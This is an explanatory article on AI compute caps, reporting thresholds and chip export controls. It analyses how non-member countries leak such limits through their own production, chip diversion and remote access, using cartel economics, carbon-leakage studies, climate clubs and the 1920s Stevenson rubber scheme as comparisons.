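# Circumvention of compute caps and capability limits by countries that do not join them

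## What are compute caps and capability limits, and who stays outside them?

A compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a stated amount of computing power, or to gather more than a stated number of AI chips where inspectors cannot monitor them. A capability limit restricts what an AI system may be able to do, regardless of how much computing power its makers used. People propose such rules because they fear that stronger systems will help attackers build weapons, upset the balance between states or escape human control. A country that does not join can weaken either kind of rule by continuing to build AI systems or by supplying people the rule was meant to stop. The share of a restriction's intended effect that those outside it undo is called leakage.

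### Compute and how to measure it

Compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system. The size of a training run is measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the later run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

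An AI chip is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations that AI needs. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a standard number format for AI. At that speed, one H100 would need about 640 years to do the arithmetic in GPT-4's training. Ten thousand would need a little over three weeks, or longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their rated speed.

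Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100e. The conversion is based on the chips' specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model each time someone uses it. The same chips can often do both, but the two jobs make different demands on them. Inference depends heavily on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Measuring compute in H100e therefore misses some of the growth in capacity to run models.

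### Four kinds of limit

Governments and researchers mean four different things when they talk about limiting AI through compute or capability. Two are law, one is only a proposal, and one is partly law and partly proposal.

Several jurisdictions have **reporting thresholds** in law. These set a size of training run above which the developer must give the government or the public some information and take some care, but they don't forbid larger runs. The best-known is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and they class it as carrying systemic risk. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute. South Korea also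 uses 10^26, but only as one criterion among several, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* page.

| Rule | Line in training compute | What the developer must do above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication only | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training content | In force; EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
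| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days; firms with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force |
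| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | Submit to monitoring above the lowest line; stop at the upper two | Proposal only |

The 10^23 threshold comes from Commission guidelines, and a model below it may still qualify as general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the date of enforcement. New York will join the list on 1 January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

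These laws affect foreign companies mainly when they do business in the countries that passed them. South Korea, for example, requires a foreign AI firm without a local office to appoint a domestic representative if it exceeds certain size thresholds, such as a million average daily users in the country. The requirement has little effect on a laboratory with no users in South Korea.

A reporting threshold also serves a different purpose from a cap, so the two have to move in opposite directions as AI advances. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, so a regulator who wants to cover only the leading models has to raise the threshold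 over time. A cap meant to hold AI below a fixed level of ability has to come down, because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

**Export controls** are also law. They bar certain goods from going to certain places or buyers without a licence. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips, with rules aimed mainly at China, and has rewritten the terms several times. The controls cover chips and their destinations but do not limit the size of a training run, so a firm that holds its chips lawfully may train whatever it can afford. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That gap does not measure the effect of the controls, since American companies also spent the most.

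**Caps on training** remain a proposal. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP.

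This is a severe limit. Grok 4 used about 500 times the permitted maximum, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for needing little compute, used about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose such a low number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they expect better methods to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP much stronger than it is now. They note that earlier treaties also set limits below what the parties already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the parties scrapped dozens of capital ships. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

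Scher and colleagues pair the ban with a limit on hardware so that compliance can be checked. Any group of chips above 16 H100e, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so they call cheating on unmonitored hardware infeasibly slow. The argument is weaker for work on existing models, because the same sixteen chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP threshold in about ten weeks.

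**Limits on capability** are the least settled of the four. Two laws already refer to capability: the EU Act lets the Commission class a model as a systemic risk based on tests and benchmarks, and California requires developers to define for themselves which abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a level of ability that no model may reach. The MIRI draft does, by banning superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so they add a presumption that anyone who trains above the compute limits without authorisation is trying to build it.

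The EU and the MIRI draft both use compute as a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Belfield gives the same reason. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the estimate without seeing the model.

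No international compute cap exists, so evidence about how one would leak has to come from chip controls and from agreements on other goods. The chip controls are an imperfect guide, because the United States imposed them on China, a rival with the money and the motive to get round them. If the United States and China led a cap together, China would be a member, and most non-members would have far fewer chips and engineers. The record of export controls may therefore overstate how much such a cap would leak through non-members. It offers little guidance on whether a great power that signed would comply.

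### Why the limits settle on chips

Export controls and the proposed caps both end up regulating hardware, because chips are easier to control than methods and trained models, which people can copy and send across a border in minutes. Customs officers can stop chips and inspectors can count them, and a developer of leading models needs thousands. Computing on that scale is also hard to conceal. Belfield calculates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030, would use tens of millions of H100e and draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

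Few firms make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of the advanced ones. TSMC uses light to print circuits onto silicon, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of that memory. The advanced packaging that joins memory to processor is also scarce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks it alongside processor fabrication and memory.

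Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He also thinks governments could use chips as an inducement by selling them only to countries that accept oversight.

The case for chips has two weak points. First, chips are hard to count precisely. Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts and press reports, and its ranges typically span a factor of two. Sales figures also don't show where chips are or how they are used. Second, Erben and colleagues find that the correlation between ability and the compute used in pre-training, the initial bulk phase of training, has weakened as developers get more from computation during inference and from data that other models generate. Belfield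 acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better methods or training spread over many sites changed the situation.

### Four kinds of outsider

Countries that have joined an agreement are its parties, and the rest are non-parties. This legal distinction does not match the practical one very well, so it helps to separate four kinds of conduct.

**A country can refuse to join and build for itself.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without global enforcement, they estimate that the next developer would undermine the pact, probably within a couple of years. These are rough figures from advocates of a global ban, and they depend on how close the followers are at the time. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation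 Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, yet the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues reply that such partial success would not be enough for AI, because they regard a single superintelligence anywhere as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government worried about more ordinary harms, such as cyberattacks, might be content with a cap that slowed most developers.

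**A country can host restricted chips or pass them on.** Even if it builds no advanced AI, its data centres can rent computing to users whom the controls shut out (remote access), or its traders can resell imported chips to forbidden buyers (diversion). Its government may have no objection to the limit, but may want the business or have too few officials to check. Rules in the exporting country cover only part of this. When Belfield wrote in 2024, American companies had to tell their government about large foreign computing jobs in their data centres, but the requirement did not cover data centres under other ownership.

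**An allied supplier can decline to match the control.** The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each hold a step in the chip supply chain that other countries cannot quickly replace, so any one of them could make a control largely ineffective even if its allies kept it. A supplier can accept an agreement's rules without formally joining it. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same solution for chips.

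**A party can break the rule in secret.** This is cheating rather than non-participation, and it would be a problem even if every country joined the treaty, but outsiders make it easier. Inspectors can check a party's declared chips against factory shipments only if they can see every factory and every resale, so they could miss chips that a non-party makes or re-exports. A cheating government could also rent machines in a country that admits no inspectors while its own data centres comply. Even a thousand unrecorded H100s, which would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, could in principle reach the draft's 10^24 ceiling in twelve days at full speed.

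## Why does a limit weaken when some producers stay outside it?

When some producers agree to make less of a good, its price rises. Producers outside the agreement can then profit by selling more, and each extra unit offsets part of the cut. Economists model this as a dominant group that restricts its output and a fringe of outsiders, each too small to affect the price, that produces as much as is profitable at that price. The model comes from the study of cartels, which restrict output to raise prices. An AI agreement would restrict chips or computing for other reasons, but outsiders would have the same incentive to produce more.

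### Working out the leak

Suppose the members cut their output by an amount equal to a share c of world output, and the price rises by a proportion p as a result. What happens next depends on three quantities:

- f is the outsiders' share of world output before the cut.
- η (eta) is the outsiders' supply elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%.
- ε (epsilon) is the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

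The outsiders' output grows by the proportion ηp. Since they make the share f of the world's output, their extra production comes to ηfp of the world total. Buyers meanwhile reduce their purchases by εp. Purchases have to fall by as much as production does, which is the members' cut less whatever the outsiders add:

εp = c − ηfp

Solving for the price rise gives p = c / (ε + ηf). Leakage is the outsiders' extra production divided by the members' cut, or ηfp / c, and putting in the value of p gives

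leakage = ηf / (ε + ηf)

The formula does not depend on the size of the cut, so in this model small and large cuts leak in the same proportion. The formula is exact for small cuts and approximate for large ones.

In this example, world output is 100, of which the members make 70 and the outsiders 30, so f = 0.3. The value of ε is also 0.3, so a 10% price rise reduces purchases by 3%. The members cut their output from 70 to 50.

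| Outsiders' supply elasticity (η) | Price rise | Outsiders' output after the cut | Fall in world output | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 31.8 | 18.2 | 9% |
| 1 | 33% | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 22% | 43.3 | 6.7 | 67% |

With η = 2, the members cut their output by 20 units, but total output falls by fewer than 7. The formula is a tolerable approximation even for a cut this large. If both elasticities stay constant as the price rises, the exact leakage at η = 1 is 55%, slightly above the formula's 50%.

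Leakage depends on demand as well as supply. If ε were 0.6 instead of 0.3, leakage at η = 1 would drop from 50% to 33%, because more buyers would go without and fewer would turn to the outsiders. A limit therefore holds better when buyers can more easily do without the good. Some buyers of AI chips, including governments, may well be willing to pay almost anything for them, which would weaken a limit on chips.

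The same arithmetic shows why an outsider might prefer the current arrangement. At η = 1, with a starting price of 1, the outsiders' revenue rises from 30 to about 53, while the members' revenue falls from 70 to about 67.

If every country in the advanced-chip supply chain joined a limit, the outsiders would start with a very small f and an η close to zero, because building a chip factory takes longer than a few months. The formula would then give little leakage at first. An established supplier that stayed out could expand much sooner. The formula counts only what outsiders make themselves, so it omits diversion and remote access, which the same price rise also makes more profitable.

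### Why leakage grows with time

In the first weeks, outsiders can do little more than run their existing plants harder. Over several years they build new ones and η rises, as happened with rubber growers outside Britain's restriction scheme in the 1920s and with oil producers outside OPEC after the price rises of the 1970s. The outsiders' share of the market also rises, and in the example with η = 1 they finish with 40 units out of 90, or 44%. If the members then made a further cut, 60% of it would leak, even if neither elasticity had changed.

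Over time, buyers also find substitutes, which helps the limit by raising ε. Leakage grows only if ηf rises faster than ε. But substitution can also undermine a compute cap, because one substitute for compute is a better training method, which lets a developer reach the same ability with less computing power.

The history of cartels fits this account fairly well. *What Determines Cartel Success* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of a wide range of empirical studies, found that cartels failed most often because outsiders entered the market or members had trouble bargaining with each other. Secret cheating, which earlier theory had stressed, was a less frequent cause. Bargaining problems sometimes eased as a cartel gained experience, but entry became more likely the longer outsiders had to respond to high prices. The average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within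 a year and some survived for decades. Much of the evidence comes from cartels that prosecutors caught, which may differ from those that escaped notice.

### Carbon leakage as a test

Leakage has been measured better in climate policy than in any other field. When one group of countries puts a price on carbon dioxide emissions and others do not, steel or cement production can move to the countries without a price. Researchers define the leakage ratio as the rise in emissions outside the group divided by the cut inside it, which is the formula above with emissions in place of output.

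Carbon also leaks through falling fuel prices. When some countries tax carbon, they burn less coal and oil, fuel becomes cheaper on the world market, and other countries burn more. The calculation mirrors the earlier case, with the outsiders' demand elasticity and the world's supply elasticity changing places. A compute cap could have the same effect on the chip market. If developers in member countries wanted fewer chips, chips would become cheaper for developers elsewhere, unless the agreement also controlled who could buy them.

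Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%, and was lower for larger coalitions. Their regression predicts 17% leakage if Europe acts alone, with 15% of world emissions, and 10% if the coalition expands to China and all the industrialised countries except Russia, with 71%. The margins of error are wide. The simple formula comes reasonably close to these figures. If f is the outsiders' share of emissions and the elasticities are chosen to reproduce the 17%, the formula gives between 6% and 7% for the wider group.

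Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a higher average leakage rate, 27%, across 25 modelling studies, with rates ranging from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions outside fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread. In their regression, leakage fell by 4.7 percentage points for each additional 10 points of global emissions under the policy, more than three times the effect that Branger and Quirion found. Some of the difference arises because many of the newer studies model only the energy sector or a few heavy industries, where leakage tends to be worse than in the whole economy.

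These forecasts all come from models that already assume something like the supply-and-demand logic above, so their agreement with it is weak confirmation. Observed data are a better test, and the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues pooled the few reliable studies of international trade and found no statistically significant leakage from emissions trading. They did find clear leakage in investment, with regulated firms in the EU and in China's pilot schemes putting more of their new capital in places without a carbon price. Models often miss this because they assume capital can't move. This pattern is what one would expect if outsiders' supply responds slowly at first and more strongly later, although the investment studies are few and measure different things.

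Two papers from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, do find leakage through trade. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3%, but the average was 14% because leakage was high in a minority of cases, especially in basic metals and small open economies. A rough calculation in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, which covers cement and steel in 140 countries, puts trade leakage at around 13% of domestic emission cuts. Earlier studies found little leakage, but Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, note that carbon prices were low when most of that evidence was gathered. Europe's most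 exposed industries also received many of their emission permits free.

Governments can respond by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. In Branger and Quirion's sample, the mean leakage rate was 6% with these border charges, compared with 14% without them. With other assumptions held constant, the charges cut leakage by about 6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues put the reduction at about 8 points. Most models of the whole economy still show some leakage, because a charge on imports does not stop fuel from becoming cheaper abroad.

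CETEx's *Reforming Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (2026) identifies two further gaps in the design of the European Union's scheme. European exporters get no rebate when they sell abroad, because the EU feared breaching world trade rules, so they are still at a disadvantage against untaxed rivals in other markets. Foreign firms can also send the output of their cleanest plants to Europe and sell the dirtier output elsewhere, which changes trade flows without reducing emissions. An AI rule that applied only to products sold in member countries would have this second gap too, since a developer could offer a compliant model there and run a stronger one at home.

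Border charges also do much less about the larger problem, which is that most emissions outside the group have nothing to do with its trade. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, calculate that even the best-designed charges would lower global emissions by only another 1.3%, which is 3.4% of the gap between what countries do in their own interest and what would be best for the world.

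### Why countries stay out

A country can benefit from others' restraint without restraining itself, which economists call free-riding. International agreements are especially vulnerable to it because no authority above states can make a country join or punish it for leaving. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers staying in to leaving and each outsider prefers staying out to joining. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

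An economics chapter from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies Barrett's reasoning to ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country removes benefits all ten equally, but only that country bears the cost, which rises with the square of the amount it removes. Countries acting alone each remove 40 units and get a net benefit of 3,800, compared with 400 units and 20,000 if all ten cooperate. Members of a partial treaty choose the amount that is best for their group, so they remove more as the group grows.

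The treaty stops growing at three members. With two members, each member gets 4,000 and each outsider gets 4,600. A third country would also get 4,600 by joining, so it loses nothing. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member, but it already gets 6,200 by staying outside while three others cooperate. The three-member treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, out of a possible 200,000.

This example has no leakage, because each outsider removes 40 units whatever the members do. The treaty still delivers only about an eighth of the possible gain. A limit can therefore fail because too few countries join, as well as because outsiders undo it.

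The figure of three members depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Other assumptions give anything from no members to full membership, but when there are many countries, a large treaty is stable only if cooperation would gain little. This is because the remaining members respond to a departure by relaxing their own efforts only slightly, which in a large group is too small a punishment to keep anyone in.

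In Barrett's model, all countries sign if only two or three share the problem. Compute is far more concentrated than emissions, with the United States and China holding most of it by Epoch AI's estimates, so an agreement between the few countries able to train leading models could be more stable than a climate treaty. The comparison is loose, though, because countries in the model want only to reduce a shared harm and gain nothing from being ahead of one another.

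### Penalties for staying out

An agreement can also change what outsiders gain by staying out. Some cartels do this by trying to drive outside firms from the market. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) modelled such cartels and found support for their predictions among cases that the European Commission had prosecuted. Governments can do it legally, as when the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

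In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club whose members keep their carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the carbon content. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not need to track emissions. It also benefits the countries that levy it, at least while it is small, because it shifts the terms of trade in their favour. Most other sanctions hurt both sides, so threats to use them are less credible.

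Nordhaus illustrates the change with the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. The figures are net benefits in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff on non-members | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on non-members | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

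Without a tariff, the United States does best by letting others act. With a tariff, it loses $15.6 billion a year on trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins and collects tariffs from the remaining outsiders. The $36.7 billion gain is the least certain figure, but even if it were zero, joining would still be better by $7.4 billion.

Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. When he started from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and applied no penalties, the coalition collapsed in every run. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, every region joined when the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, the coalition needed a tariff of about 5% to capture most of the possible gains, and at $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

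The failure at $100 matters to anyone who wants to copy the design, because the cost of membership rises steeply as the rule gets stricter, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. A mild rule therefore needs only a small penalty. Accepting a compute cap as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose would be costly, and a government that expected advanced AI to transform its economy or its army might choose to pay a tariff of a few per cent instead.

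Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Hagen and Schneider (2021) allowed retaliation and found that sanctions made membership less attractive when the coalition was small and more attractive when it was large. Sanctions therefore help only a coalition that has already grown large without them, and the added trade barriers can leave the world worse off even if the coalition expands. Their summary, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, describes both Europe and the United States as indispensable members.

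Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also let outsiders retaliate, but their results are more hopeful. A club founded by the EU and the United States could bring in every country at a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, cutting global emissions by 18.6%. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two-thirds of the ideal reduction. The EU alone could achieve a third of the ideal. The two papers seem to differ mostly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour treat the founders as committed and choose the highest carbon price that every other country will accept, while Hagen and Schneider ask whether members, including early ones, would want to remain. On either account, a club needs large economies at its centre, and a club for AI chips would also need the countries that make them there.

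A uniform tariff on non-members also conflicts with present trade law, so Nordhaus would amend the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. He warns that the danger to the open trading system outweighs the benefits of the idea unless the climate gains are clear. Even the milder border charges are intensifying trade tensions, according to IISD's *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026* (2026). Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both joining and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus's simulations also cover only a single period, so they cannot show whether a club would hold while its rules tightened year after year. He took up this shortcoming of early club models in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

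### When one outsider is enough

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the damage depends on total world emissions. If a coalition cuts 100 tonnes and 14% leaks, meaning emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes, world emissions still fall by 86 tonnes. Leakage makes each tonne saved about 16% more expensive, but the policy still lowers world emissions as long as leakage stays below 100%. Leakage could exceed 100% only if production moved to places that pollute much more per unit. The highest estimate without border charges in Branger and Quirion's sample was 41%.

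Some harms do not add up in this way. If the danger is that anyone builds a system of a certain power, one outsider that crosses the line causes the whole harm, however well everyone else behaves. A percentage can be very misleading in this case because it compares what leaked with what the members gave up, while the danger depends on the absolute amount that ends up in one place.

A low leakage rate can still leave outsiders with enough chips for a large training run. If members take 10 million H100-equivalents out of unrestricted use and outsiders replace 1% of them, leakage is very low by the standards of carbon policy. But the 100,000 replacement chips, running at full speed, could repeat the training run behind Grok 4 in roughly two months. If members instead withdraw only 1,000 chips and outsiders replace half, leakage is 50%, but the 500 replacement chips would need more than 30 years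 to do the same run.

How the chips are distributed also matters. The 100,000 chips threaten this limit if one developer holds them. If fifty countries have 2,000 each and do not pool them, each would take about eight years. The leakage formula does not distinguish these cases because it uses only the total.

The incentives also differ from those in Barrett's example, where a country stays out because it benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. If crossing the line would harm every country, including the one that crosses it, then a government that believes this has its own reason to stop and mainly needs assurance that others will stop too. A government that doubts the danger expects to gain more from crossing the line when its rivals hold back. The stability of such a limit therefore depends less on tariffs than on whether the governments able to cross the line agree about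 the consequences.

Nordhaus mentions a related problem but does not model it. If total emissions had a catastrophic threshold, many combinations of national cuts could keep the world below it. An agreement might then survive one country's departure but would not be stable if several countries joined or left.

How much outsiders weaken a limit on AI depends on the harm. A single developer could build the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear, while the damage from AI-assisted fraud or hacking probably grows with the number of capable systems and users. Even where one outsider is enough to cause the harm, an incomplete limit can delay it. A developer with 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000 would need about 19 months for the Grok 4 training run, though better training methods developed in the meantime would shorten that.

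## What happened to commodity agreements that left producers out?

Several governments have limited output of rubber, oil or tin while other large producers did not join them. Britain's restriction of rubber exports in the 1920s is the clearest case, because one large rival stayed out and export figures survive for both sides.

### The Stevenson rubber scheme, 1922–1928

By 1920 most rubber came from plantations in Asia, mainly in British Malaya, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia). American factories used about three-quarters of the crop, largely for tyres. That year a trade slump and longer-lasting tyres left growers with far more rubber than they could sell. The British growers' association asked for a voluntary 25% cut in output, but there were too many producers of too many nationalities for it to work.

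In October 1921 the British government appointed a committee under James Stevenson, an economic adviser. According to *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926* (Wueschner, 2000), the committee at first opposed rubber restriction because the Dutch would not support it. A year later it recommended restriction anyway. Britain invited the Dutch government to impose a similar limit, but it refused, as the colonial secretary, Leo Amery, confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 1925).

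The scheme began on 1 November 1922. Official committees assessed how much each estate could produce. An estate paid a small duty on exports up to a set percentage of that amount, and exporting more raised the duty to prohibitive rates. The percentage began at 60 and changed each quarter with the average London price. It rose by 5 points if the price was at least 15 old pence a pound, and by 10 if it was at least 18. If the price was below 12 pence, the percentage dropped to 55, and it could then fall by another 5 points each quarter until the price recovered to 15 pence.

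The Dutch refusal left only part of the colony's rubber outside the scheme. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* (1930), published by the British government, British-owned estates produced 25% to 30% of the colony's rubber and agreed to follow the scheme voluntarily. The colony's other estates and its many native smallholders could sell as much as they liked.

| Year | Average New York price (US cents a pound) | Exports from British Malaya (tons) | Exports from the Dutch East Indies (tons) |
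|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 17.3 | 215,000 | 95,000 |
| 1923 | 29.6 | 195,000 | 123,000 |
| 1924 | 26.1 | 180,000 | 152,000 |

From 1922 to 1924, Malaya's rubber exports fell by 35,000 tons while Dutch exports rose by 57,000, so the two colonies together shipped more rubber at the end of the period than at the start (Hansard, *Rubber exports*). Yet the London price averaged 15 pence in 1923 and 14 pence in 1924, almost exactly what the British wanted, because demand was growing too (Wueschner). The scheme therefore supported the price well even though it had already failed to reduce total exports. A compute cap would have to meet the harder test, since its purpose is to limit total compute or the largest single user.

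The outsiders also gained more than the members. At New York prices, the value of Malaya's exports rose by about a quarter between 1922 and 1924, while that of Dutch exports rose about 2.4 times. Amery conceded in Hansard that stable prices must benefit growers outside the scheme, but expected no lasting harm to British interests.

Comparing 1924 with 1922 understates how much rubber the scheme held back, because Malaya could have exported more by 1924. In 1926, when growers could export their full standard production for most of the year, Malaya shipped about 286,000 tons. If it could have shipped as much in 1924, the scheme held back roughly 106,000 tons that year, and the extra Dutch rubber replaced a little over half of that. Some of the Dutch growth would have happened anyway. Rubber trees take five or six years to bear, and growers planted almost none between 1920 and 1922, so the extra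 rubber must have come from older plantings and harder tapping.

In 1924 manufacturers bought only what they needed from week to week, the price dropped below 12 pence, and the quota fell to 50%. Then American drivers switched to a new low-pressure tyre that needed about two more pounds of rubber. The London price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 pence in June. The quota could rise only a few points each quarter, so growers did not regain full exports until February 1926. According to a study of 54 cartels that Levenstein and Suslow review, the rubber cartel of 1923 to 1928 had the highest markup, 400% above marginal cost, against an average of 45%.

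American buyers tried to develop their own supply. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, recommended that Congress spend $500,000 on a search for new sources of rubber, including $100,000 for experimental planting in the Philippines and elsewhere. The tyre maker Firestone started a programme in Liberia, and other Americans tried Brazil. These projects came too late to affect the scheme. Around the time it ended, the United States used about 70% of the world's crude rubber and controlled about 3%, according to the newspaper report *Crude Rubber*.

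Tyre factories responded much faster. In 1926 they used 20 pounds of reclaimed rubber, recovered from old goods, for every 100 pounds of crude, and they redesigned the low-pressure tyre to need no more crude rubber than the old type. The trade had expected American consumption to grow by 25,000 tons that year, but according to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* it fell by about 25,000. That 50,000-ton difference was nearly as large as the rise in Dutch exports between 1922 and 1924. Some of the saving was temporary, because the cheap tyres wore out quickly and their owners had to replace them in 1928 and 1929. Better training methods could likewise offset a compute cap by reducing the compute needed, and could do so sooner than any new chip factory.

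The price of rubber fell from 56 pence in December 1925 to 21 pence in June 1926. Frank and Musacchio, in *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930*, attribute the decline mainly to competition from Dutch and other plantations. The speed of the fall suggests that American efforts to save rubber mattered more, since no grower could have expanded that much in six months. Dutch competition better explains why Britain could not restore the price. The government raised its target price to 21 pence and from May 1927 held exports at 60% again, but members were losing sales to the Dutch East Indies, which shipped about 229,000 tons that year, almost as much as the 242,000 or so from Malaya, the largest member producer.

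Britain ended all its rubber controls on 1 November 1928, and the London price fell to 8.5 pence that month. The high prices of 1925 had led native growers in the Dutch East Indies to plant heavily. Some of the new trees replaced exhausted ones, and none could produce a commercial crop before about 1930. Planting, the outsiders' slowest response, therefore added to supply only after the controls had ended, when the Depression was already cutting demand.

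### The 1934 agreement

During the Depression, the price of rubber fell below 2 pence a pound. Dutch growers now suffered from the glut as much as British ones, and in 1934 the Dutch and French empires joined Britain in controlling exports. According to The Spectator's *Rubber Restriction* (1934), the agreement covered about 90% of world production.

Its sponsors also wanted a lower price. J. G. Hay, one of the negotiators, thought 7 to 8 pence was fair, about half the original Stevenson target, and the agreement promised to consult manufacturers. A moderate price gives outsiders less reason to plant and buyers less reason to economise. But the Spectator's writer thought the wider coverage was a danger, because a group that controlled nearly all production could more easily push the price too high. According to *The Most Modern Way*, the economists P. T. Bauer and K. E. Knorr later attacked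 the agreement as a device to protect European investors and blamed it for stagnant yields.

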